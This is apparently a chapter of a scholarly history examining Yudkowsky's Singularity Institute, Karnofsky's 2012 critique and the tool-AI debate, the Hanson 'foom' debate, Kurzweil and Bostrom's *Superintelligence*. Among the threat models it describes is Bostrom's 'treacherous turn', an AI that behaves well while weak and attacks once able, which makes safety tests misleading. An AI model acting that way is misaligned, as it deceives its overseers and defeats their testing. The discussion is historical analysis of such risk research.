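XiXiDu, a German member, asked a more basic question in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation). He could follow much of the reasoning but could not tell whether it rested on anything solid, and he called it a castle in the air. No third party had examined the reasoning. He wanted to know why Vernor Vinge, Marvin Minsky and other well-informed people were not using all their influence to warn the world. "What do you expect me to do, just believe Eliezer Yudkowsky?" he wrote.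 Yet he was a donor, and he said he already knew the arguments and was now asking for something more.

Yudkowsky answered XiXiDu point by point, mostly with a reading list. It included his debate with Robin Hanson about whether an AI would improve itself suddenly, a technical book on nanotechnology, and his own essays on quantum physics. He was busy preparing for the Summit and asked other members to find the links. He said XiXiDu had not read enough to expect to judge the case for himself. He also thought scientists were unlikely to review such long arguments, because they would gain no prestige from it.

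Yudkowsky wrote that with enough reading, XiXiDu would either follow the arguments well enough to stop worrying about what other people thought, or get "a visceral sense of the quality of reasoning being higher" than anything he had seen before. Following the arguments is the screening off that Yudkowsky had described in 2007. The visceral sense is much closer to what Weber called recognition, because a reader can have it without checking anything. Yudkowsky admitted that some readers would neither follow the arguments nor get this sense.

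XiXiDu replied that if someone had good arguments that a particle collider might destroy the universe, he would want to hear from experts who had no connection with that person. Another member told him he just wanted a brochure. That was unfair, but a short document listing the premises and the evidence for each would have met much of his request.

Ben Goertzel had the technical background that XiXiDu lacked, and he knew the institute from the inside. It had helped fund his OpenCog project in 2008 and given him the title of Director of Research, and he was still one of its advisers. In October 2010 he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which attacked the belief that anyone who builds an advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a proof of its safety will very probably wipe out the human race. An AGI is a machine with broad intelligence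 like a person's, rather than a program for one task.

Goertzel could not find a clear argument for this belief anywhere, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. In the version of the essay that the futurist organization IEET published, he therefore assembled the argument himself from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
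- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon diverge from them.
- Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- Such a takeoff will probably end badly unless the AI's design is provably friendly.

He found the first premise plausible and doubted the other three. He also doubted that anyone could provide the proof. The proof would have to assume the current laws of physics, which physicists might revise, and somebody would have to define "safety" as a precise mathematical goal. He preferred to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and to study their ethics by experiment.

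A LessWrong member replied that Goertzel had misunderstood the second premise. In the member's view, the greater danger was that programmers would underestimate how hard it is to put roughly human values into a machine at all, rather than that those values would drift. This correction made the argument stronger. Goertzel had written the essay after commenters on his blog told him they hoped his project would fail, and one of them compared building an unproven AI to committing the Holocaust. That comparison counts as evidence on DUTY, though Goertzel thought the commenter probably had no direct connection with the institute. The institute stayed on good terms with him. In January 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began a public debate with a list of points on which the two agreed.

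### Karnofsky's objections to the plan

Karnofsky had meanwhile continued his own inquiry. When he interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, he gathered that they were not yet asking GiveWell to recommend the institute to new donors. He still wondered what to tell existing donors, and asked whether the institute was, in stockbrokers' terms, a "hold" or a "sell".

On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He published the post only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there. For a long time he had assumed that his doubts reflected his own ignorance, and some of the institute's supporters had told him so. By 2012 he had read most of the Sequences and talked at length with supporters and with knowledgeable people outside the institute, and he no longer thought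 his objections came from ignorance.

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had designed a Friendly AI with a formal argument for its safety, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He put the chance of catastrophe at more than 90 percent even then. The programmers might have expressed their values wrongly, the values might have terrible consequences that nobody foresaw, or the AI might have a false picture of the world. He thought complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them as they go, and the first real test of this plan would come when someone switched the AI on.

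Karnofsky then proposed an alternative that he thought the institute had ignored, which was to build an AGI as a tool instead of an agent. A tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and explains the result to a person, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that an AGI could too.

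The institute's writers had discussed "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, but they usually pictured either a hostile mind locked in a box or one with goals carefully designed to make it want to help. Karnofsky's tool would have no wants, and therefore no reason to deceive its user. It could even help people work out how to design a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier theories unnecessary. He argued that by preparing to build an agent, the institute was promoting a more dangerous approach than that of ordinary programmers.

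Karnofsky also thought the institute's picture of the future was too specific. He argued that specialized programs might change the world so much before anyone built an AGI that existing theories about AGI would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. He thought there was an over 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

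He put the chance that the distinction would matter at less than 10 percent and, if it did, the chance that a Friendly AI would turn out well at less than 10 percent. He did not combine the two estimates, but multiplying them gives the plan less than a 1 percent chance of working. Both were personal judgments, and he admitted that he had no tight argument for the first.

Many supporters had told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. He considered this a case of "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a small sum and promises an astronomical reward. If a large enough reward always outweighs its small probability, the victim has to pay anyone who promises one. Karnofsky pointed out that Vassar and Yudkowsky also rejected this kind of argument. They therefore needed to show that the institute had a reasonable chance of success.

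### A demand for a track record

The rest of the post was about the institute's staff. GiveWell normally looked for charities repeating something that had already worked. Nobody had built a Friendly AI, so Karnofsky had to judge whether the staff were capable of it. His complaints appear under separate headings in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, which another member posted because the original discussion had become too long to follow.

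Karnofsky thought an organization making such important claims should have won more impressive endorsements if it had argued them well. Supporters had named Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no public statement in which either endorsed the institute's specific views. Based on their talks at the Singularity Summits, he thought both disagreed with those views.

He also thought the institute produced little for the size of its staff. Most of their time seemed to go to LessWrong posts, rationality training and other work with little connection to AI, and Yudkowsky was planning popular books. Notes from the 2011 interview support this complaint, since they show that Vassar was planning a panel of prominent experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet and nutrition. The 2009 theft also bothered Karnofsky because it came to 22 percent of that year's budget.

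Karnofsky's most personal criticism concerned rationality. The institute's supporters often implied that they reasoned better than other people, and some had offered him the Sequences as evidence. He had enjoyed the essays and disagreed with very little in them, but he wrote that sensible essays on what makes a good basketball player would not show that their author could play. He quoted Yudkowsky's remark that a rationalist should be the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility", and looked for evidence of this, such as successful businesses, prestigious prizes, clear innovations, wealth or power.

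These things are evidence about the people making the argument, not direct evidence about whether a superhuman AI would be dangerous. Such evidence is most useful to someone who cannot settle the argument himself. Karnofsky had tried to settle it and thought the institute's reasoning too vague to refute, so screening off did not help him. He was in effect asking for credentials, but he did not require a doctorate, and a profitable start-up would have impressed him. The demand was fair because the institute was about to launch CFAR, and a teacher who claims a practical skill should expect students to ask what he has done with it.

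Karnofsky predicted that unearned confidence would do further damage, because an organization that believes it is unusually rational would tend to blame disagreement on other people's irrationality and have less reason to improve its arguments. Vassar's reported reply to multifoliaterose fits this description well.

### The publication record

The institute had published much of its most important work itself, including *Creating Friendly AI*, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* and a long paper by Yudkowsky on timeless decision theory. Its best-known work with an outside publisher was two chapters by Yudkowsky in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection from Oxford University Press, one on biases in judging such risks and the other on AI. His long paper on the design of general intelligence had appeared in 2007 in a book Goertzel co-edited. In 2011 Yudkowsky presented a paper on the complexity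 of human values at a conference in a series Goertzel had founded.

The number of papers rose under Muehlhauser. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) drew on psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are too complex to specify easily. It was a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic collection that also included a chapter by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon.

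None of these works appeared in a leading AI journal or at a major AI conference. Most went to editors who were already interested in superhuman AI, one of whom had written the "Scary Idea" essay. The most valuable citation was in the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which discussed Friendly AI and referred readers to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. It showed that two leading specialists considered the question worth a student's attention, though a citation is weaker than an endorsement.

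Like Karnofsky, some LessWrong readers were unimpressed by the institute's work. One told a researcher associated with the institute that he had thought of the papers more as outreach than as research, because they defended points he considered obvious, such as the likelihood of human-level AI before 2100. Another thought the people at the institute were more like philosophers than scientists and asked for an example of actual science on the site.

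### What the institute conceded

Yudkowsky did not concede the argument for tool AI. In an early comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, apparently by him, he allowed that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent. But he argued that the danger lies in a powerful program's mathematics, however reassuring its English label, and that a badly designed tool would go wrong in much the same way as a badly designed agent. He added that if Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist he considered unusually smart, designed a tool AI, it would kill him.

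Yudkowsky's full answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, began by thanking Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of a detailed and well-meant critique. He classified tool AI as a kind of oracle that makes plans and does not modify itself. He and Muehlhauser also disputed the charge that the institute had neglected the idea. They argued that tool AI had not been the obvious solution to pioneers such as Minsky, and that other critics had each proposed a different obvious solution. They said that comparing such proposals was part of a Friendly AI researcher's work, and that a self-improving agent was only one of the designs under consideration.

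Other members gave more concrete reasons for doubt. One noted that people could follow a tool's long, complicated plan without understanding it, and so carry out something they would never have chosen. A systems administrator said that in his own job he writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably he lets it act, because he doesn't want to keep being interrupted. His point is more persuasive than Yudkowsky's early comment because it depends only on the ordinary wish to save time. Karnofsky had partly anticipated it. He thought that anyone reckless enough to unleash an agent would also ignore theories of Friendliness, so the right protection was security against such people.

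Muehlhauser conceded nearly all of Karnofsky's criticisms of the organization. After reading a draft of the post, he told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky published this comment near the top of the post and called it a significant mark in the institute's favor.

In the comments, Muehlhauser then listed the institute's recent improvements. It had consolidated its bank accounts, which three or four people now checked regularly, and acquired a donor database and a strategic plan. He had no management experience, but said he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts advised, consulting people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. He wanted to say that the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying", because when he telephoned its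 advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

Yudkowsky first replied that the improvements would have been impossible without more money. Several readers objected that many of them cost very little. He then explained that he had known he could not run the organization. The people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and donations had kept it going until Muehlhauser arrived.

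One reader worried that because the institute had overlooked the basic books on running a nonprofit, it might also have overlooked the basics of AI when it disagreed with mainstream researchers. Another, commenting on Muehlhauser's longer *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, had discussed the theft with a friend who was studying accounting. They found no sign that an outside accountant audited the institute, and the friend said he would never donate to an organization without an audit.

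### What counted as proof

LessWrong members gave Karnofsky's post the highest score of any post on the site, a position it held for years. One commenter wrote that the institute desperately needed to hire someone like him. Not everyone who praised the post had changed their mind. One member thought Karnofsky had mostly summarized complaints that people on the site already made. Another had often heard there that donating to the institute was a good idea, and said that Karnofsky had "greatly persuaded" him otherwise. In a thread on *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden's advice*, a participant said his last donation had gone to a malaria charity because he thought the payoff from the institute was highly uncertain.

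The aftermath looks much more like scholarship, where a good critic gains standing and the people he criticized answer him or correct their work, than like the loss of followers that a charismatic leader suffers when he fails to supply proof. The institute's donations rose by about half in 2012, so its supporters did not desert it, although loyal followers might also have given more in response to an attack. The treatment of Karnofsky is better evidence, because loyal followers would not usually have rewarded the attacker.

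Karnofsky's standing with the institute's leaders also seems to have grown. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him questioning Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about who was doing what. In January 2014 they asked him to explain his own views because Muehlhauser had previously guessed them wrong (*Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*, 2014).

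The Singularity Institute had other reasons to listen to Karnofsky. GiveWell advised donors, and Cari Tuna, who ran a foundation with a very large fortune to give away, commented on a draft of his post. So did Alexander Kruel, known on LessWrong as XiXiDu. Kruel had asked for outside evidence two years before Karnofsky, and Yudkowsky had told him to go and read. The same reply would not have worked on Karnofsky, whose post was much more careful than Kruel's and who had already done most of the reading. But Karnofsky's position surely helped him too, and we can't separate its effect from that of his arguments by comparing the two cases.

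The institute did not produce the prizes or commercial successes that Karnofsky had suggested as evidence, but many members accepted other proof. Some were satisfied by the quality of Yudkowsky's essays, and others were impressed by the institute's candor. After Muehlhauser's blunt comments about its past, one reader wrote, "I just fell in love with SI." These readers took an admission of incompetence as evidence of good character, as Yudkowsky's regular readers probably had when he confessed his early mistakes about AI. The institute's candor was a virtue, but it didn't show that the institute could do the research.

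The institute also began to offer evidence that outsiders could check. A workshop in November 2012 led to a mathematical result about how a system of logic can assign probabilities to statements about itself, and the mathematician Paul Christiano was still developing it in October 2013. Yudkowsky's next task at that point was to write up a list of open problems in Friendly AI. Mathematicians could find errors in such work without trusting anyone's rationality, though they could not tell whether it would ever make an AI safer.

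Some supporters may not have wanted proof. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied mainly on the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the institute the best charity. Donors who reason this way will not leave when a leader fails, because they never expected much success. Neither Weber's theory nor the ordinary practice of scholars describes such donors.

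On PROOF, Yudkowsky's case mostly resembles a scholar's. His failure as a manager damaged his credibility in that role, but readers continued to respect him as a thinker, and only a few took the failure as a reason to doubt his other claims. But by 2012, Friendly AI research had produced no result that could fail in public, so his reputation in his own specialty had not yet faced a comparable test.

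Karnofsky announced in September 2016 that he had changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI and now considered them an outstanding cause for philanthropists. His organization gave MIRI $500,000 that year but said it had strong reservations about MIRI's research.

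## Kurzweil, Hanson and Bostrom

Karnofsky had looked for outside recognition of the Singularity Institute and found none, but other writers on superhuman AI had plenty. Ray Kurzweil had invented machines that people bought, Robin Hanson taught economics, and Nick Bostrom ran a research institute at Oxford. All three expected machines to surpass human intelligence, and many of their readers also read Yudkowsky. Comparing their reception with Yudkowsky's is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of his lack of credentials.

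| | Highest degree | Position | Where he published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Bachelor's, MIT | Inventor and entrepreneur | Bestsellers from commercial publishers |
| Hanson | Doctorate in social science, Caltech | Economics professor, George Mason University | Journals and a blog |
| Bostrom | Doctorate in philosophy, London School of Economics | Professor, Oxford | Journals and Oxford University Press |
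| Yudkowsky | None | Research fellow at the institute he co-founded | Blogs and the institute's own papers |

### An inventor's timetable

In the 1970s Kurzweil developed a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people, and later worked on music synthesizers and speech recognition. Time credits him with 39 patents, 19 honorary doctorates and the National Medal of Technology. He came to forecasting by studying technology trends to time his inventions. He explained in *The Singularity* that most inventors fail because the market isn't ready for what they have made.

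Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, extended these trends into a history of the universe in six epochs. The epochs run from physics and chemistry through life, brains and technology to a merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally to the universe "waking up". Each epoch builds on the products of the last and so moves faster. Kurzweil thought people miss this acceleration because they expect progress to continue at a constant rate. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty.

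Kurzweil then calculated that the Singularity would come in 2045. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform about 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. A world that spent a trillion dollars a year on computing would then be adding about 10³⁵ calculations per second of capacity each year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

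This calculation covers only hardware, and a fast computer also needs a program before it can think. Kurzweil expected to get the program by scanning the brain and copying how it works. He wrote more than fifty pages answering critics, including those who said exponential trends run out and software improves much more slowly than hardware. He also discussed unfriendly AI and mentioned Yudkowsky's work on it, but doubted that any technical method could give complete protection.

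In 2007 Yudkowsky divided ideas about the Singularity into three schools and put Kurzweil in a different one from his own. Kurzweil's school assumes steady exponential progress and extrapolates the curve to predict dates. Vernor Vinge's school holds that nobody can predict what will happen once minds smarter than ours exist. Yudkowsky favored the third, based on I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines, which someone can accept without trusting any of Kurzweil's curves.

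Kurzweil and Yudkowsky also asked different things of their readers. Kurzweil wanted people to stay alive until technology could stop them from aging. David Kushner's profile *When Humans & Machines Merge* describes him at 61, taking 150 pills a day for this purpose. He also sold supplements through a company he started with a physician. Like Weber's exemplary prophet, he followed the path he recommended. Yudkowsky thought living to see the Singularity would do nobody any good unless someone had first solved Friendly AI.

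Kurzweil's record gave him opportunities that Yudkowsky did not get. Bill Gates called Kurzweil "the best person I know at predicting the future of artificial intelligence". Congress invited him to speak when it was considering a bill on nanotechnology. Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded and Google backed, opened on a NASA campus in 2009, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate program.

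Critics ridiculed Kurzweil despite this record. In Kushner's profile, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier calls the Singularity a new religion, and "a particularly kooky one at that". John Horgan attacked Kurzweil in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, which lists Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's early patron, among Kurzweil's admirers. If critics could call a much-honored inventor the prophet of a new religion, Yudkowsky's lack of a degree can't be the only reason he faced a similar charge. Even with a degree, he would probably have faced it because of the promise of immortality.

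Cannon (2014), a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, thought the religious language was the reason for Kurzweil's fame, and meant this as praise. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*, Cannon pointed out that Kurzweil was a successful inventor long before people recognized him as a thought leader, and that this recognition came after Kurzweil adopted the language. The order of events is right, but Kurzweil had also started writing popular books about the future, and a publisher is more likely to take such a book from a famous inventor.

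Kurzweil had built a reading machine that anyone could test, and Yudkowsky had no comparable proof, but the machine is weak evidence for predictions about 2045. Dated forecasts are better evidence. In 2010 Kurzweil graded those he had made for 2009 and judged 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited through LessWrong later gave him a considerably lower score, so at least some of Yudkowsky's readers did not accept Kurzweil's own assessment.

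### What the scholars of religion studied

Several academics took the religious comparison seriously. The scholar of religion Amarnath Amarasingam argued in a 2008 article that futurology was a new religious movement, with charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and ideas of salvation. He assumed the futurists' predictions would come true and used rational choice theory, which treats religions as competitors for customers, to ask whether futurology could win followers from the older faiths. He thought a discussion of its charismatic leaders should also include Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Eric Drexler, who had popularized nanotechnology. Both had doctorates and had written popular books, but a list of writers and their books does not show how readers treated them.

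In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books on robotics and AI, whose authors hoped to escape the body by copying their minds into machines.

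Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, looked for the books' readers. In a survey of robotics enthusiasts, which he promoted through a hobby website, 30 percent had read at least one such book. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these ideas before. These findings show how familiar people were with Moravec and Kurzweil, but not whether they agreed with them. Geraci also noted that robotics research does not depend on belief in their ideas.

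Geraci does not mention Yudkowsky or the Singularity Institute, and his categories would only partly fit them. Yudkowsky hoped for an end to death and a transformed world. But in Geraci's account, apocalyptic writers expect God or evolution to bring about the new world regardless of what people do, whereas Yudkowsky thought it depended on what people did.

Geraci's treatment of Hanson suggests that the categories were too broad. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity, and Geraci counted Hanson's essay as one of two "advancing faith" in it. Hanson had argued from economic history, estimating that output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in industrial societies. Another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two earlier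 speedups are weak evidence for a third, but a skeptic can check Hanson's figures without having faith in the Singularity.

James Hughes, a sociologist and former director of the World Transhumanist Association, wrote about Yudkowsky. He called the Singularity Institute the "messianic" version of Singularitarian belief and considered its plan to build a protective machine magical thinking. He made this case in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, to which Yudkowsky also contributed, and repeated it in a 2012 article.

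Hughes had better data than Amarasingam or Geraci, but it did not cover Yudkowsky's readers. He surveyed members of his own association, which had about 5,000 members in 2007. More than nine in ten attributed human progress to human effort rather than divine help, and only a minority expected a Singularity by 2050. He judged the institute by its stated aims and did not interview or survey its supporters. He also belonged to the left wing of the transhumanist movement and complained that libertarians and Singularitarians had campaigned to push the left off the association's board.

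One of Hughes's remarks is relevant to COMMAND. He found it puzzling that so few people who expected machines to destroy humanity had done more than give a couple of dollars to Friendly AI research. The institute's recruits and large donors had done much more, but he was right about most readers. Their response was weaker than an ethical prophet would expect from followers who believed the world was about to end.

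Kurzweil enjoyed the comparison between Singularitarianism and religion, and put a photograph of himself as a street prophet with a sign about the Singularity in his book. Other Singularitarians were indignant. Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* argues that the idea is atheist because people will use science to "supersede God's hypothetical supernatural powers", a claim that a religious believer could cite as evidence of a rival faith.

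An anonymous editor gave a more careful reply on Wikipedia's page about Singularitarianism, listing ways the Singularity differs from the Christian Rapture: its outcome is uncertain and depends on human action, insiders get no privileges, and nobody takes revenge on unbelievers. These points fit Yudkowsky's view better than Kurzweil's, since an unfriendly AI would kill those who had warned about it along with everyone else. Roko's argument had contradicted the point about revenge, which may be one reason it caused such trouble.

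LessWrong members conceded that some enthusiasts behaved religiously. One pointed to a Facebook group called Singularity 2045, which asked supporters to message friends or strangers about the Singularity on the first day of each month, at 20:45 or earlier. Another observed that a religion also includes practices such as worship and prayer, so similar beliefs alone do not make something a religion. Singler was the only scholar writing about this community who studied LessWrong's discussions closely, and her work was about fear of a machine rather than obedience to a man.

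Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's audiences did overlap in person. Kurzweil was a director of the Singularity Institute for several years and spoke at its conferences. In *The Singularity Cult* (2025), Horgan recalls debating Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit as the "token skeptic" in front of "hundreds of true believers". He says they laughed at his joke about having once become a godlike computer during a drug trip.

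### Could one project outrun the world?

Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky at much greater length. He had spent nine years as an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA before his doctorate. In 2008 they argued on Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it would outpace everyone else, a scenario readers called "foom".

The main exchange began in November, when Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It plans to make tools that help it make better tools, keep them to itself, and so outgrow the rest of the economy. Sensible investors would doubt the plan. Hanson compared it to the work of Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to improve the methods by which his own team made improvements. Engelbart's laboratory invented the computer mouse but did not come to dominate the economy.

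Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not changed his team's brains. Their brains still limited how well they could invent the next device, so the feedback was weak. An AI, however, could redesign the mind that does the inventing. He also argued from evolution that a modest change in a brain's design can lead to an enormous gain in power, since humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet humans have been to the moon. He inferred that an AI might go from below human ability to far above it in days or weeks.

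Yudkowsky compared the threshold for self-sustaining improvement to the one in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor produces an average of k neutrons in the next generation. If k is 0.99, one neutron leads to about 100 in all and the reaction dies out. If k is even slightly above 1, the number keeps growing until something stops it. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement might likewise keep dying out for years, then sustain itself after one more small advance.

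The analogy explains how a sudden change could happen, but it gives no reason to think that improvements to a mind multiply as neutrons do in a chain reaction. Hanson objected to the whole method because he wanted theories already tested on many past cases, and he thought Yudkowsky had invented his abstractions for this one. Yudkowsky answered that no mind had yet rewritten itself, so a trend from economic history could not settle the question.

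Hanson based his case on how innovation usually works, with most progress coming from many small improvements made by different people who buy, copy and steal them from one another. He believed intelligence is mostly a large stock of useful knowledge, with no single secret at its core, and he admired CYC, a project whose staff had spent decades typing common-sense facts into a computer. He also noted that the pioneers of farming and industry had not kept the gains to themselves, because others learned from them. He expected AI to transform the economy very quickly, with all of it changing together.

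A made-up example shows where they differed. Suppose a project does 1 percent of the world's AI research, and nobody else can copy its discoveries. One insight that made it 100 times as productive would let it do slightly more than all its rivals combined. Ten insights that each made it 60 percent more productive would also be enough, since 1.6 to the tenth power is about 110. But if rivals copied each insight within a few months, the project would never be more than one or two insights ahead. Yudkowsky's argument therefore required either a very large discovery or a long series of smaller ones that rivals could not quickly copy.

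The two met again on 29 June 2011 for a live debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that those who start an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger share of the world it creates than the pioneers of farming or industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. Hanson reported on his blog that the audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. He played down his victory because he thought contrarians usually win such debates. The combined vote for the two sides fell from 85 to 65, so the debate may have made more people unsure than it converted.

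Summing up afterwards, Hanson agreed that a large enough insight into the architecture of thinking could produce the scenario Yudkowsky feared, but he still did not believe such insights were likely. Yudkowsky granted that ordinary innovation spreads but still thought self-improving AI would be an exception. Neither changed his conclusion. This ought to have bothered both of them, because the mathematician Robert Aumann had proved in 1976 that two perfect Bayesian reasoners with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly continue to disagree. Hanson had published on this problem, and Yudkowsky spent part of December 2008 trying to explain why they were violating the theorem.

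### What the professor lent

Hanson gave Yudkowsky something like a credential by arguing with him for weeks. Readers who could not judge Yudkowsky's arguments could at least see that a professor thought them worth answering. The blog published both men's essays and carried the name of its sponsor, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, so a newcomer in 2008 had little reason to ask about Yudkowsky's education.

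Hanson's endorsement carried less weight than a leading computer scientist's would have, because he was known for defending unusual ideas and risked little by discussing another one. He also rejected Yudkowsky's central forecast, so readers who deferred to Hanson should have become less worried about foom, although they might have thought better of Yudkowsky as a thinker.

The debate is strong evidence against DUTY. Hanson rejected the belief that made the institute's work seem urgent, and in one post he warned that imagining a race for total victory could make people more hostile to their rivals. Yudkowsky disagreed without accusing him of bad faith. In 2013 MIRI published the whole exchange as a free book, including all of Hanson's criticism. Both men kept their readers, unlike the rival charismatic leaders in Weber's account.

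Yudkowsky also used the criticism in a long technical report that MIRI published in 2013. He recast the dispute as a question about returns on investment, asking how much extra thinking power an AI would gain from the thinking it put into improving itself. He did not claim to have the answer, and he seems to have accepted some of the criticism.

### *Superintelligence* and its debts

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* with Oxford University Press in the summer of 2014. By then he had known Yudkowsky's ideas for well over a decade. Both had written on the Extropians' mailing list, which Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* describes as a group of only about 100 people. Members of a group that small pick up ideas from conversation and forget where they came from, so it is hard to establish who had an idea first. Three of the book's arguments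 have different histories.

Bostrom's first claim is that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still want almost anything. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, because he pictures intelligence and goals as separate axes of a graph. In a 2003 paper he had described a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into factories for them. Yudkowsky was giving up his belief that a superintelligence would be ethical at about the same time, and he used paperclips as an example on the Extropian list that year. In the same paper, Bostrom recommended "friendliness", Yudkowsky's word, as an AI's top goal. Each had evidently been reading the other. The basic idea was not original to either of them, since the philosopher David Hume had separated reason from desire in the eighteenth century.

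Yudkowsky has a clear claim to another argument, about how suddenly an AI might seem to overtake us. He argued in 2008 that the village idiot and Einstein, whom people tend to place at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, would be almost the same point on a scale covering all possible minds. An AI could take years to reach the village idiot's level and then pass Einstein soon afterwards. Bostrom quotes this passage from Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom had co-edited, and includes a diagram of the longer scale.

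Yudkowsky also originated coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal about what people would want if they knew more. Bostrom names him, quotes his definition and explains the reasons for it over several pages. Unlike Yudkowsky, Bostrom then compares the proposal with others, such as telling the AI to do whatever is morally right. He also relates it to older work by philosophers who defined the good as what an ideally informed observer would approve.

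Bostrom repeatedly cites Yudkowsky's work, including papers that no journal had refereed, and discusses Karnofsky's idea of a tool AI. His own additions include what he named the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because good behavior helps it gain strength, and attacks only when it can win. Laboratory tests of its behavior would therefore be misleading.

He restated the dispute over foom as an equation:

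rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI does most of the work on itself, its optimization power rises as it gets smarter. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as quickly. Yudkowsky had used "optimization power" in his essays, but readers could follow the book's argument without having read them.

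### The same case under two names

*Superintelligence* reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, and Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, praised it. In August 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Gates recommended it the next year. No text by Yudkowsky had been received comparably well.

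The book's opponents also treated it differently from Yudkowsky's work. The philosopher John Searle attacked it in the *New York Review of Books*, arguing that computers have no beliefs or desires and so no motive to kill anyone. Critics of Yudkowsky, by contrast, had often started with the man, as Horgan did when he wrote about the arrogance of the autodidact. Farrell's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, written in 2023, still introduces Yudkowsky as "a self-taught AI researcher" and mentions his Harry Potter novel. Both statements are true, but one reader complained that they were ad hominem attacks with no bearing on whether his ideas are right.

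This is the best evidence on SEPARABILITY from the period. Many people who had never read Yudkowsky, or had not taken him seriously, accepted a case he had helped to construct, so its appeal did not depend on him. Joseph Smith's revelations would not have kept their appeal if someone else had presented them without him. The clearest example is Yudkowsky's comparison of the village idiot and Einstein, which Bostrom quotes almost unchanged.

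Hanson, who already knew the arguments, noticed less difference. In July 2014 he reviewed Bostrom's book in a blog post titled "I Still Don't Get Foom". He wrote that he had the same problem with one of its main premises as he had always had with Yudkowsky's views, and that almost no other reviewer had mentioned it. He could check the argument himself, and Bostrom's position at Oxford didn't impress him.

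Bostrom's success does not show exactly how much credentials mattered, because other things had also changed before his book came out. AI was much more impressive in 2014 than when Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences. In 2012, neural networks began to recognize images far better than earlier programs had. In January 2014, Google bought the AI company DeepMind for several hundred million dollars and agreed to set up an ethics board. In May, Stephen Hawking, two other physicists and Russell warned about superhuman AI in a British newspaper, naming MIRI among the few groups working on the problem. In June, Musk said he had invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on the technology.

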